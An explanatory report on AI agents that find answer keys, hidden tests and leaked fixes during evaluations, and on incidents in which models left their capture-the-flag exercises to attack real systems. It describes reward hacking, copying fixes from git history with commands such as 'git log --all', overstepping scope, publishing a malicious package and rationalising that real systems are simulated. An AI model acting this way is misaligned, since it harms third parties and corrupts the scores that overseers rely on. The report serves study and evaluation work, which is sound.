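# Agents searching their environments for grader files, answer keys and leaked solutions

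## What is an agent scored on, and where can the answers be found?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps. It runs commands, edits files or browses the web, then uses the results to decide what to do next. Companies and researchers measure agents by giving them tasks with a checkable result, such as a bug to fix, and scoring what they submit. Some agents look for the tests, the grading code or a stored answer instead of doing the task. In 2024, OpenAI's model o1 found that its security exercise was broken and got the secret text through the software hosting the exercise. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

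### One task from start to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for many of today's coding tasks with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported problem, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, each a problem that a human developer had already fixed.

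OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents 500 tasks from SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The task text is a user's report that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the variable `kern` has no value yet. The agent gets this report and a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix.

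The copy sits in a sandbox, an isolated computer in which the agent's commands run. The sandbox is usually a container, a closed-off file system with its own programs. The harness is software that gives the model the task and its tools, runs each command the model writes, returns the output and collects the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and gathers the grades, but this report uses "harness" for both. An agent on the `kernS` task would typically search the code for the function, run the failing example, edit a few lines so that `kern` always has a value, and rerun the example. The full record of the run, including the model's reasoning and every command and output, is called the trajectory.

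The agent submits a patch, which is the difference between its edited code and the original. The grader, the program that turns a result into a score, applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. One test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. It fails on the original code and must pass on the patched code. Other tests passed before the patch and must still pass, to check that the agent didn't break one function while fixing another. The task counts as resolved if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

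The agent isn't shown the hidden tests or the reference solution behind this score. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the change that SymPy's developers made. The tests and the patch were both public before anyone turned the bug into a task.

Other benchmarks have similar parts. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four for each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks: an instruction, a container, a test suite and a worked solution. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag, and the grader checks whether the string is correct. Question-answering benchmarks store the correct answers in an answer key.

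### What the number is for

In evaluation, the score is a benchmark result, which developers publish with a new model and customers use to compare models. It can also inform safety decisions. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its measures of model autonomy, a risk category in its internal policy on dangerous capabilities.

In reinforcement learning, developers use the score to train the model. The model attempts a task several times, and the grader's verdict on each attempt becomes its reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then makes whatever the model did in the better attempts more likely. If two out of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and a failing one is 0.25 below it. In a simple version of the method, this difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and strength of the adjustment.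 Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), who trained teams of agents for *Avalon-M1*, point out that popular methods give every token (word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. If the attempt passed, a clever diagnosis, a pointless detour and a command that happened to print the answer all become more likely.

Training tasks often have the same form as benchmark tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith as training environments that share SWE-bench's format of a code repository plus tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers produce such tasks automatically. Their pipeline splits an accepted change into its fix and its tests, restores the code to its earlier state, and keeps the task only if the grader fails the buggy code and passes the human fix. This check confirms that the tests distinguish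 the fix from the bug, but the grader examines only the final state of the code, so a pass doesn't show how an agent got its patch.

### Reward hacking and reward information

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. It is possible because, as Rogero explains, scores are proxies. For example, passing tests is a proxy for working code. A patch that made `kernS` return the right expression only for the one reported input would pass the new test. An agent could write that patch without secret information, since the input is in the bug report. Other hacks depend on reward information, which is anything that reveals how the grader computes the score or which output would earn it.

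The most direct kind is the answer itself, such as a gold patch, a flag or an entry in an answer key. An agent can use it without understanding the problem. It may also be very short. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one gold patch that only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places, to fix a bug that let usernames in the web framework Django end in a line break.

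A second kind is the rule by which the grader checks the answer, such as the hidden tests or a marking scheme. Seeing this rule helps an agent most when the task description leaves something out. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the agent must fix a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible as given, but an agent that had read the test could copy the warning from it. The screened set also has this problem. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from that set that the model o3 did not consistently solve, and found that 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct fixes.

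The third kind is knowledge of how the grader works, such as where it keeps its files, what it restores before scoring and what it times. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The grader compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program traced the chain of running functions back to the grader, found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, and returned it instead of computing its own. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

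Taking the answer out of the grader's memory is reading, while disabling the synchronisation is altering the grader. Searching for reward information counts as reading, whatever the agent does with it afterwards. Reading and altering need separate defences, as *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) showed with scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks whose evaluation code was in the agent's workspace. Scoring with a clean outside copy of that code stopped all the tampering but none of the reading of held-out test data. Blocking access to the data stopped all the reading but none of the tampering. When language models worked unscripted, half of the runs included an attempt to tamper and none included an attempt to read the held-out data. That rate is a poor guide to current agents, because the models were small and it pools two agent designs, but the result about defences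 does not depend on the model because those attacks were scripted.

### Solution contamination

Researchers disagree about whether reading grader files or answers is cheating. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count read-only inspection of the test infrastructure as reward hacking, because the study's policy did not prohibit it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the question as one of measurement. In CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define solution contamination as the case where "a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". They distinguish this from grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring without doing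 what the task was meant to require.

In CAISI's definition, "improperly" means that the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the situation that the test imitates. For example, a programmer with a new bug can read the manual and the project's past changes, but not the fix that a colleague will write next month. The definition does not depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or ought to have known better. CAISI's *Background* treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question. Evaluators can therefore apply the definition without judging what a model intends.

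Contamination and gaming can occur in the same run. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain mentions an agent that obtained hidden test files and then hardcoded the expected error message.

In training-data contamination, the model saw the task or its solution during training and may recall it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce some gold patches or details of task texts. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new patterns and the line numbers of the change. A run that draws on such memory may not include any lookup. Solution contamination, by contrast, happens during the run, so the trajectory normally contains the commands that fetched the information. CAISI notes that it can also affect a benchmark newer than the model. New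 tasks therefore protect against recall, but an agent can still look up the fix if it is already on the web.

### Where reward information ends up

The reasons are mostly practical. A grader has to run its tests somewhere, and the sandbox already has the right software installed. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) explains that on Terminal-Bench the agent can generally reach anything built into the container, but the test folder is added only just before the tests run. Zarov and colleagues trained on 147 environments and found several that had the test files in place from the start, and another that returned the names of the hidden tests after every failed submission. In all, 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback text, attached metadata or error messages.

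Repository history can leak the answer when a task is built from a bug that has already been fixed. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, stores a project's successive states, so a full copy made today includes changes made after the bug report. If a task builder restores the files to their state at the time of the report but keeps the history, an agent can find the fix with a command or two. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes leaks through history or web search in all four agent benchmarks for which it gives results. Anthropic also observed Claude gaining an advantage on some internal tasks by examining what previous attempts had left in git.

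Configuration files hold a task's settings, and CAISI once found a flag in one. Leftover build files and installed programs can be newer than the task. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The sandbox contained a copy of jq built after the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug with it. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution. The grader's memory is exposed when the grader and the submitted program run together, as in o3's case. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) avoids this by running each grader in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work.

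Outside the sandbox, agents can find answers on public web pages, including the original fixes on GitHub and walkthroughs that competitors post after security contests. Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face carry whole benchmarks so that other researchers can run them. Blocking internet access is not always practical. CAISI allowed it on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages they needed, and o3 used it to read newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. Storing answers privately helps only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. *SlackBench* (2026) gave agents an access token that also opened the benchmark's own repository, and in rare instances agents took the reference answers from it.

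### What it does to scores and to training

When an agent can look up answers, its score reflects both its skill at the task and its skill at finding solutions. Jain had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, and the auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving the fix. With the repository history sealed and the internet restricted, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than 63% would suggest, so Opus could evidently solve many of the bugs whose fixes it looked up. Access to answers can also change rankings, which may matter more. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the open setting but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the sealed one. The size of the distortion varies with the model and the setup. Hamin and Edelman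 found far less in CAISI's older logs, where solution contamination accounted for successes in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a capture-the-flag benchmark, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

In training, a successful search earns reward. Zarov and colleagues removed the later changes from the repository histories in one of their environments, but in a subsequent audit, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The lookup may not account for the whole gap, because the sessions may have differed in other ways too. But a training algorithm that gives every step of an attempt the same credit makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the visit to GitHub, whether or not the visit helped.

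## What did o1 do when its capture-the-flag task was broken, and what do newer models do?

Before releasing its o1 models in September 2024, OpenAI tested them on more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges from hacking competitions. It had picked challenges with a working environment, but in one attempt the target never started, and the model got the flag anyway. OpenAI (2024) describes the run in the o1 system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks.

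### How o1-preview got the flag

o1-preview was supposed to attack flawed software in a container, but a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure stopped the container from starting, so the model could not connect to it. The model treated this as a possible fault in DNS, the system that turns machine names into network addresses, and scanned the network for the container. Instead, it found the management interface of Docker, the software that ran the containers on the evaluation's host machine. A configuration mistake had left this interface accessible to the model.

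The model used the interface to list the containers, identify the broken one and briefly try to work out why it had failed. It couldn't fix the fault. It then started a new copy of the container with the start-up command changed to print the file containing the flag, and read the flag in the container's log.

The model was the "pre-mitigation" o1-preview, a research-only version without the released model's extra safety training. OpenAI presents the run as one noteworthy example and gives no count of similar ones, so it shows that the model could do this, but not how often it did. OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that better reasoning contributed to more reward hacking on tasks that were underspecified or that bugs should have made impossible.

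Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found in these tests were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple Python trick where the organisers expected an advanced one. These shortcuts still solved the challenges. In the run with the broken container, however, the model got the flag without attacking the vulnerable software, so its success was not evidence of the skill the challenge was meant to measure.

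o1 sent commands to a machine outside its own container through an interface that was already open. It did not break any isolation to do this, so popular retellings in which it escaped its sandbox are wrong. OpenAI did not rely on the containers or the host's virtual machine for security, and its infrastructure remained secure throughout.

### Troubleshooting or gathering resources?

OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects of models. It also sees elements of power seeking and of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. By its account, when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources, in this case access to the Docker host, and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

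The model's early steps look like troubleshooting. Scanning the network is a sensible way to find a machine that doesn't respond, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model already knew about the Docker interface. The model first used the interface to diagnose the broken container, a step it could have skipped if its only goal had been to get the flag.

When the model changed the container's start-up command, it went from trying to repair the container to retrieving the flag directly. Restarting the container unchanged would have been another attempt at repair, and if it had worked, the model would still have had to break in. Administrators sometimes start a faulty container with a different command to see what is wrong inside, but this command printed the flag, which would not help find the fault.

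The resource-gathering interpretation fits the end of the run better than the beginning. The model got access to the host while it was still looking for its target, so it did not seek that access as a substitute for solving the challenge. It used the access for a new purpose only after the repair failed. OpenAI doesn't report any use of the host beyond getting the flag.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the assignment is to look for a secret, so an agent's looking for one proves little. The important questions are where it looks and what it does when the intended route is closed. o1-preview found another route on the test network, and two years later Anthropic's models could search the public internet.

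### Four exercises with an open internet connection

When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, adds a fourth and studies the first three in depth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

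There were seven runs in these incidents, and in four of them the model attacked the same company. In each run, a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours on a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside firm. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but did not list the systems in the exercise or limit where they could look for the flag. Because of a misconfiguration, the models did have internet access.

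An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had the problem most like o1's. In January 2026, it broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. It also explored its surroundings, got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. In its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), it treated these systems as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages and considered that they might belong to an outsider in only 1%.

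An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured. While looking for it, the model reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

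Claude Opus 4.7 still had a working target, but after about 1,800 actions it had not found the flag, which was the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its users as real, but it still downloaded user records and deleted an account as it tried to work out which user's name was the flag. It continued until the real company's system stopped responding.

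Claude Mythos 5 left the exercise much sooner. It reached the internet by its 30th action, out of almost 1,900. By its 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that the target would install it. Anthropic finds it plausible that the exercise's designers intended something like this, but isn't sure. At action 81, the model noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided the internet was probably simulated.

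The model published the package about 1,300 actions later. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it. The model interpreted these systems as scripted actors in the exercise, and it used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

The false statement about internet access probably does not fully explain such behaviour. In a separate capture-the-flag test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Unlike the four incidents, that test provides a rate, but only for one model on one exercise.

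### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems it encountered were part of the simulation. The company judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It was also encouraged that its most recent model, the internal one, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) changed the diagnosis. It identified motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It still held that the set-up had contributed, because the prompt was wrong about the internet and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated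 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The first report had relied on the models' chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

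To check those statements, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each command output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% while it was deliberating about the question. The models could evidently recognise much of the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a model told it is in a simulation has grounds to doubt a realistic-looking output, but that can't easily explain how Mythos 5's answers changed over the run.

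Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the share had fallen to near zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note (27% of answers) than when it didn't (13%).

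Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can make things up. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so even after the withdrawal, it remains unclear what, if anything, the model believed.

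### What changed the models' behaviour

Resampling avoids some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed a detail and re-ran the model many times from there. If the model was acting as it did because it thought its target was fake, evidence that the target was real should have made it stop.

Extra signs that the target was a real system mostly changed what Mythos 5 wrote. When these signs were added just before it committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as without them. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet changed this behavior. The model then never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

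Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so Anthropic varied the signs of permission instead. Without any change, the model engaged with the company's system in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding unauthorised access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading rather than altering or attacking anything. A forceful note from the operator cut the figure to zero. This fits the model's answers to questions, in which it usually claimed to be authorised, though it had not checked. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

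The internal research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looked in July. Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. So the evidence did matter to this model, but the original stop may have been lucky. A small chance of stopping at each action could still make a stop likely over a long run if the decisions are fairly independent, but Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

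Reminders about scope often stopped the model, but their effect faded within a few turns. Anthropic inserted an instruction that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without this reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this fading a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The result casts some doubt on its suggestion in July that clearly stating the scope in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. A reminder in the middle of an attack is different from a rule given at the start, but in a run of nearly 1,900 actions the model is soon many turns past the prompt.

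Permission to quit had a stronger effect on the research model. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if a fault made it impossible. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, around when the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Together with the Opus 4.6 version's eight attempts to quit, these results suggest that at least some of these searches continued because the agent had no working way to report a broken task.

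Most of these replays begin partway through a run, with the model's earlier actions already in its context, and in the longer ones another Claude model simulates the command outputs. They are therefore better evidence about what stops an agent that has already strayed from its task than about what makes it stray.

### A task with no solution in scope

Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test to watch models from the start. The test's only solution lay outside the stated scope, whereas the prompts in the original incidents had not stated a scope. A language model acted as an automated auditor, running the scenario and simulating a realistic internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

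Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two later models. Anthropic also set coding tasks outside cybersecurity that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in the first test and tried to cross the boundary in the second.

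| Model | Severely harmful action, capture-the-flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The later models clearly improve on Mythos 5 in both tests. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on the capture-the-flag test, where Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady trend. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order of the models, because the results depend on details of the auditor.

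Replays of the real incidents had similarly uneven results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. But at the point where the internal research model had turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

The absolute rates probably overstate how often such actions would occur in a fixed environment, since the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another problem, which Anthropic could not remove, is that in every severely harmful run the model had expressed the view that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of these runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. Unlike in the incidents, the environment in this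 test really was simulated, and a model that acts harmfully after correctly spotting a simulation might behave better on the real internet. The PyPI incident is a reason not to count on this, because there Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

Later models may make such tests even harder to interpret. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make the results look too good. The bias could also make them look too bad, since the harmful runs in the capture-the-flag test were the ones in which the model called the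 situation fake. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

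## How do coding agents find the finished fix instead of writing one?

o1-preview had to go outside its container to get the flag. A coding agent may not have to go anywhere, because the sandbox for an old bug sometimes contains the fix. If it doesn't, the fix is usually on GitHub.

### Why a rewound repository can still contain the fix

The builder of a SWE-bench-style task takes an accepted pull request and rewinds the project to the commit just before it. A commit is a saved version of the project with a short note on what changed.

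Resetting a project's files to an earlier commit leaves the later commits stored in the repository. For example, a toy project might have four commits. Commit A creates a program that reads spreadsheets. B adds a feature but accidentally makes the program crash on empty rows. C fixes the crash, and D updates the manual. The task builder copies the project from GitHub with all four commits and runs `git reset --hard B`. The files return to their state at B, including the bug, and the visible folders contain nothing from C or D.

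But C and D are still in a hidden folder called `.git`, where Git keeps every commit. Each commit records the one before it but not the one after. `git log` starts at the current commit and works backwards, so from B it never reaches C. `git log --all` starts from every label in the repository, including other branches, release tags and a note of where GitHub's main branch stood when the repository was copied. That note still points to D, so the command finds D and then C.

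| Command run after rewinding to B | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| `git log` | B, A |
| `git log --all` | D, C, B, A |
| `git show C` | the fix, line by line |
| `git cherry-pick C` | the fix, applied to the agent's own files |

If the builder removes the link to GitHub, Git also deletes its record of GitHub's main branch, but a release tag on D would still lead back to C. Even if no labels lead to a commit, Git normally keeps it for some weeks, and an agent can find it through Git's log of recent positions.

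### The pytest trajectory

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents were reading future commits in this way. In their best-known example, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on the task pytest-6202, in which the Python testing tool pytest misprinted some test names because one line of code replaced every `.[` with `[`. The agent listed the whole history with `git log --all` and found the later commit that removed the replacement. It wrote that the bug "was already identified and fixed in later versions of pytest" and that it needed to apply the same fix to its older version.

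The agent openly described the job as bringing a known fix to an old release, which maintainers do all the time. But the task was supposed to test whether it could work out the fix itself.

The benchmark's maintainers called the leak simply a bug. Their code for removing future history hadn't removed enough, so they changed the containers to make the later commits unavailable. They concluded that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, without changing the overall trends. They also said that only recent models seemed to exploit it.

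That conclusion was probably right for the leaderboard at the time, but the maintainers had no count to support it. They had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories. Outsiders could check the trajectories themselves, because SWE-bench publishes them for leaderboard submissions. CAISI at NIST recommends publishing trajectories so that outsiders can do this.

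Two months later, a member of the team checked indirectly by comparing every submitted patch with the gold patch, ignoring comments and files the gold patch didn't touch (SWE-bench, 2025). On average, 6.7% of the patches in a SWE-bench Verified submission matched exactly, or about 34 of 500, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. One outlier had 78.7%, but this was due to an upload mistake. The file held 2,236 patches instead of 500, and only 16 of the relevant 500 matched. The team decided to query any future submission above 20%.

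Wholesale copying on the leaderboard therefore seems unlikely. But the comparison can't detect an agent that reads the fix and then writes its own version. A match doesn't prove a lookup either, since a one-line bug may have only one natural fix, or the model may have memorized the fix in training. Copying did inflate at least one later score. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Researchers then found that the model had used `git log` to copy the answer in 24.4% of its trajectories, and the corrected score was 76.2%.

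### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

In June 2026, Cursor published a much larger check of this kind, its audit of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Jain gave the auditing model 731 trajectories, the same number as there are tasks in the benchmark's public set. For each one, it read the problem statement and everything the agent had done, then judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer or derived its own. It did not see whether the run had passed, so a passing result could not make it more likely to conclude that the agent had retrieved the answer.

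It classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieval. In 57% of all runs, successful or not, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it searched the `.git` folder for the future commit and extracted the patch.

One of Jain's examples of an online lookup comes from Apache Druid, a database. The agent requested pull request 14092 from GitHub's API and displayed only the names of the changed files, although the reply also contained the changes themselves. Even the file names are a big help in a large project, where finding the right place to edit can be half the work. In the example of history mining, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 took the fix more directly, displaying the fixing commit with `git show` and applying it with `git cherry-pick`.

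Cursor then built a sealed harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the `.git` folder with a new single-commit repository, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for a proxy that lets the agent install packages from approved registries. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost when Cursor moved them from the standard harness to the sealed one. For Claude and GPT models, it uses results at the highest reasoning setting that Cursor lists.

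| Model | Loss on SWE-bench Pro | Loss on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | not given | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | under 1 | 0.3 |

Cursor sells Composer 2.5 and competes with the companies whose models it audited. It also promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built on private code, as an alternative to public ones. But the study probably wasn't meant to flatter Cursor's product, because Composer 2.5 had the largest loss of any model, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Jain says that Cursor therefore doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for Composer.

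Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more. The Claude results fit this, with losses rising from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 to 4.8. But GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4, and Jain acknowledges that GPT models show no such escalation. More reasoning doesn't always mean a larger loss either. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at its low reasoning setting, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max. Cursor also saw more hacking attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

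### What the drop in score can prove

Opus 4.8's drop from 87.1% to 73.0% is good evidence that open access raised its score, but weaker evidence about how many bugs it could have fixed without help.

A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and about 400 of those (63%) used a retrieved fix. In the sealed harness, Opus passed about 534 tasks. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, and sealing made no difference to the 236 or so passes without retrieval, then Opus also solved roughly 300 of the 400 looked-up tasks without the lookup, or about three in four. The 14-point difference is therefore closer to how much retrieval raised the score than the auditor's 63%, which measures how often the agent used a retrieved fix.

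The auditor may also have made mistakes, and Jain gives no error rate or comparison with human judgement. It would be hard to classify runs in which the agent had already worked out a fix and then looked up the official one to check it, because the lookup may not have changed the agent's fix.

Sealing also stops an agent in Cursor's harness from reading online documentation or the project's past commits, either of which could help it solve a bug honestly. This probably explains little of the drop in scores, because Opus 4.6 lost the same access and its score fell by less than one point. It could explain more if the newer models rely more heavily on documentation and past commits, which Cursor did not test. Cursor also blocked the web and the commit history together, so its scores don't separate their effects.

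The sealed score doesn't measure skill alone either, because models can still recall fixes from training, as OpenAI found when it tested models on SWE-bench Verified. Agents might also get fixes from package registries, which Cursor's proxy lets them reach. CAISI at NIST caught agents installing newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Jain describes Cursor's proxy as a best-effort control.

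Faults in the benchmark complicate the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. In some of them, as in the scikit-learn task from the original SWE-bench, the hidden tests require details that the description leaves out. An agent that copies the official fix includes those details without knowing that they matter. Part of the 14-point drop may therefore come from tasks that no one could reliably solve from the description, and failing those is weak evidence of poor coding ability. Other broken tasks have tests that are too lax, which helps both honest and dishonest runs.

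### History on its own

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, provides a cleaner test of Git history. The researchers blocked the network during the tasks so that agents could not look up fixes online. They then noticed that the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual still held the reference fixes. The code that built the containers removed future commits from Python projects, but for projects in other languages it only removed the link to GitHub and left the local history intact.

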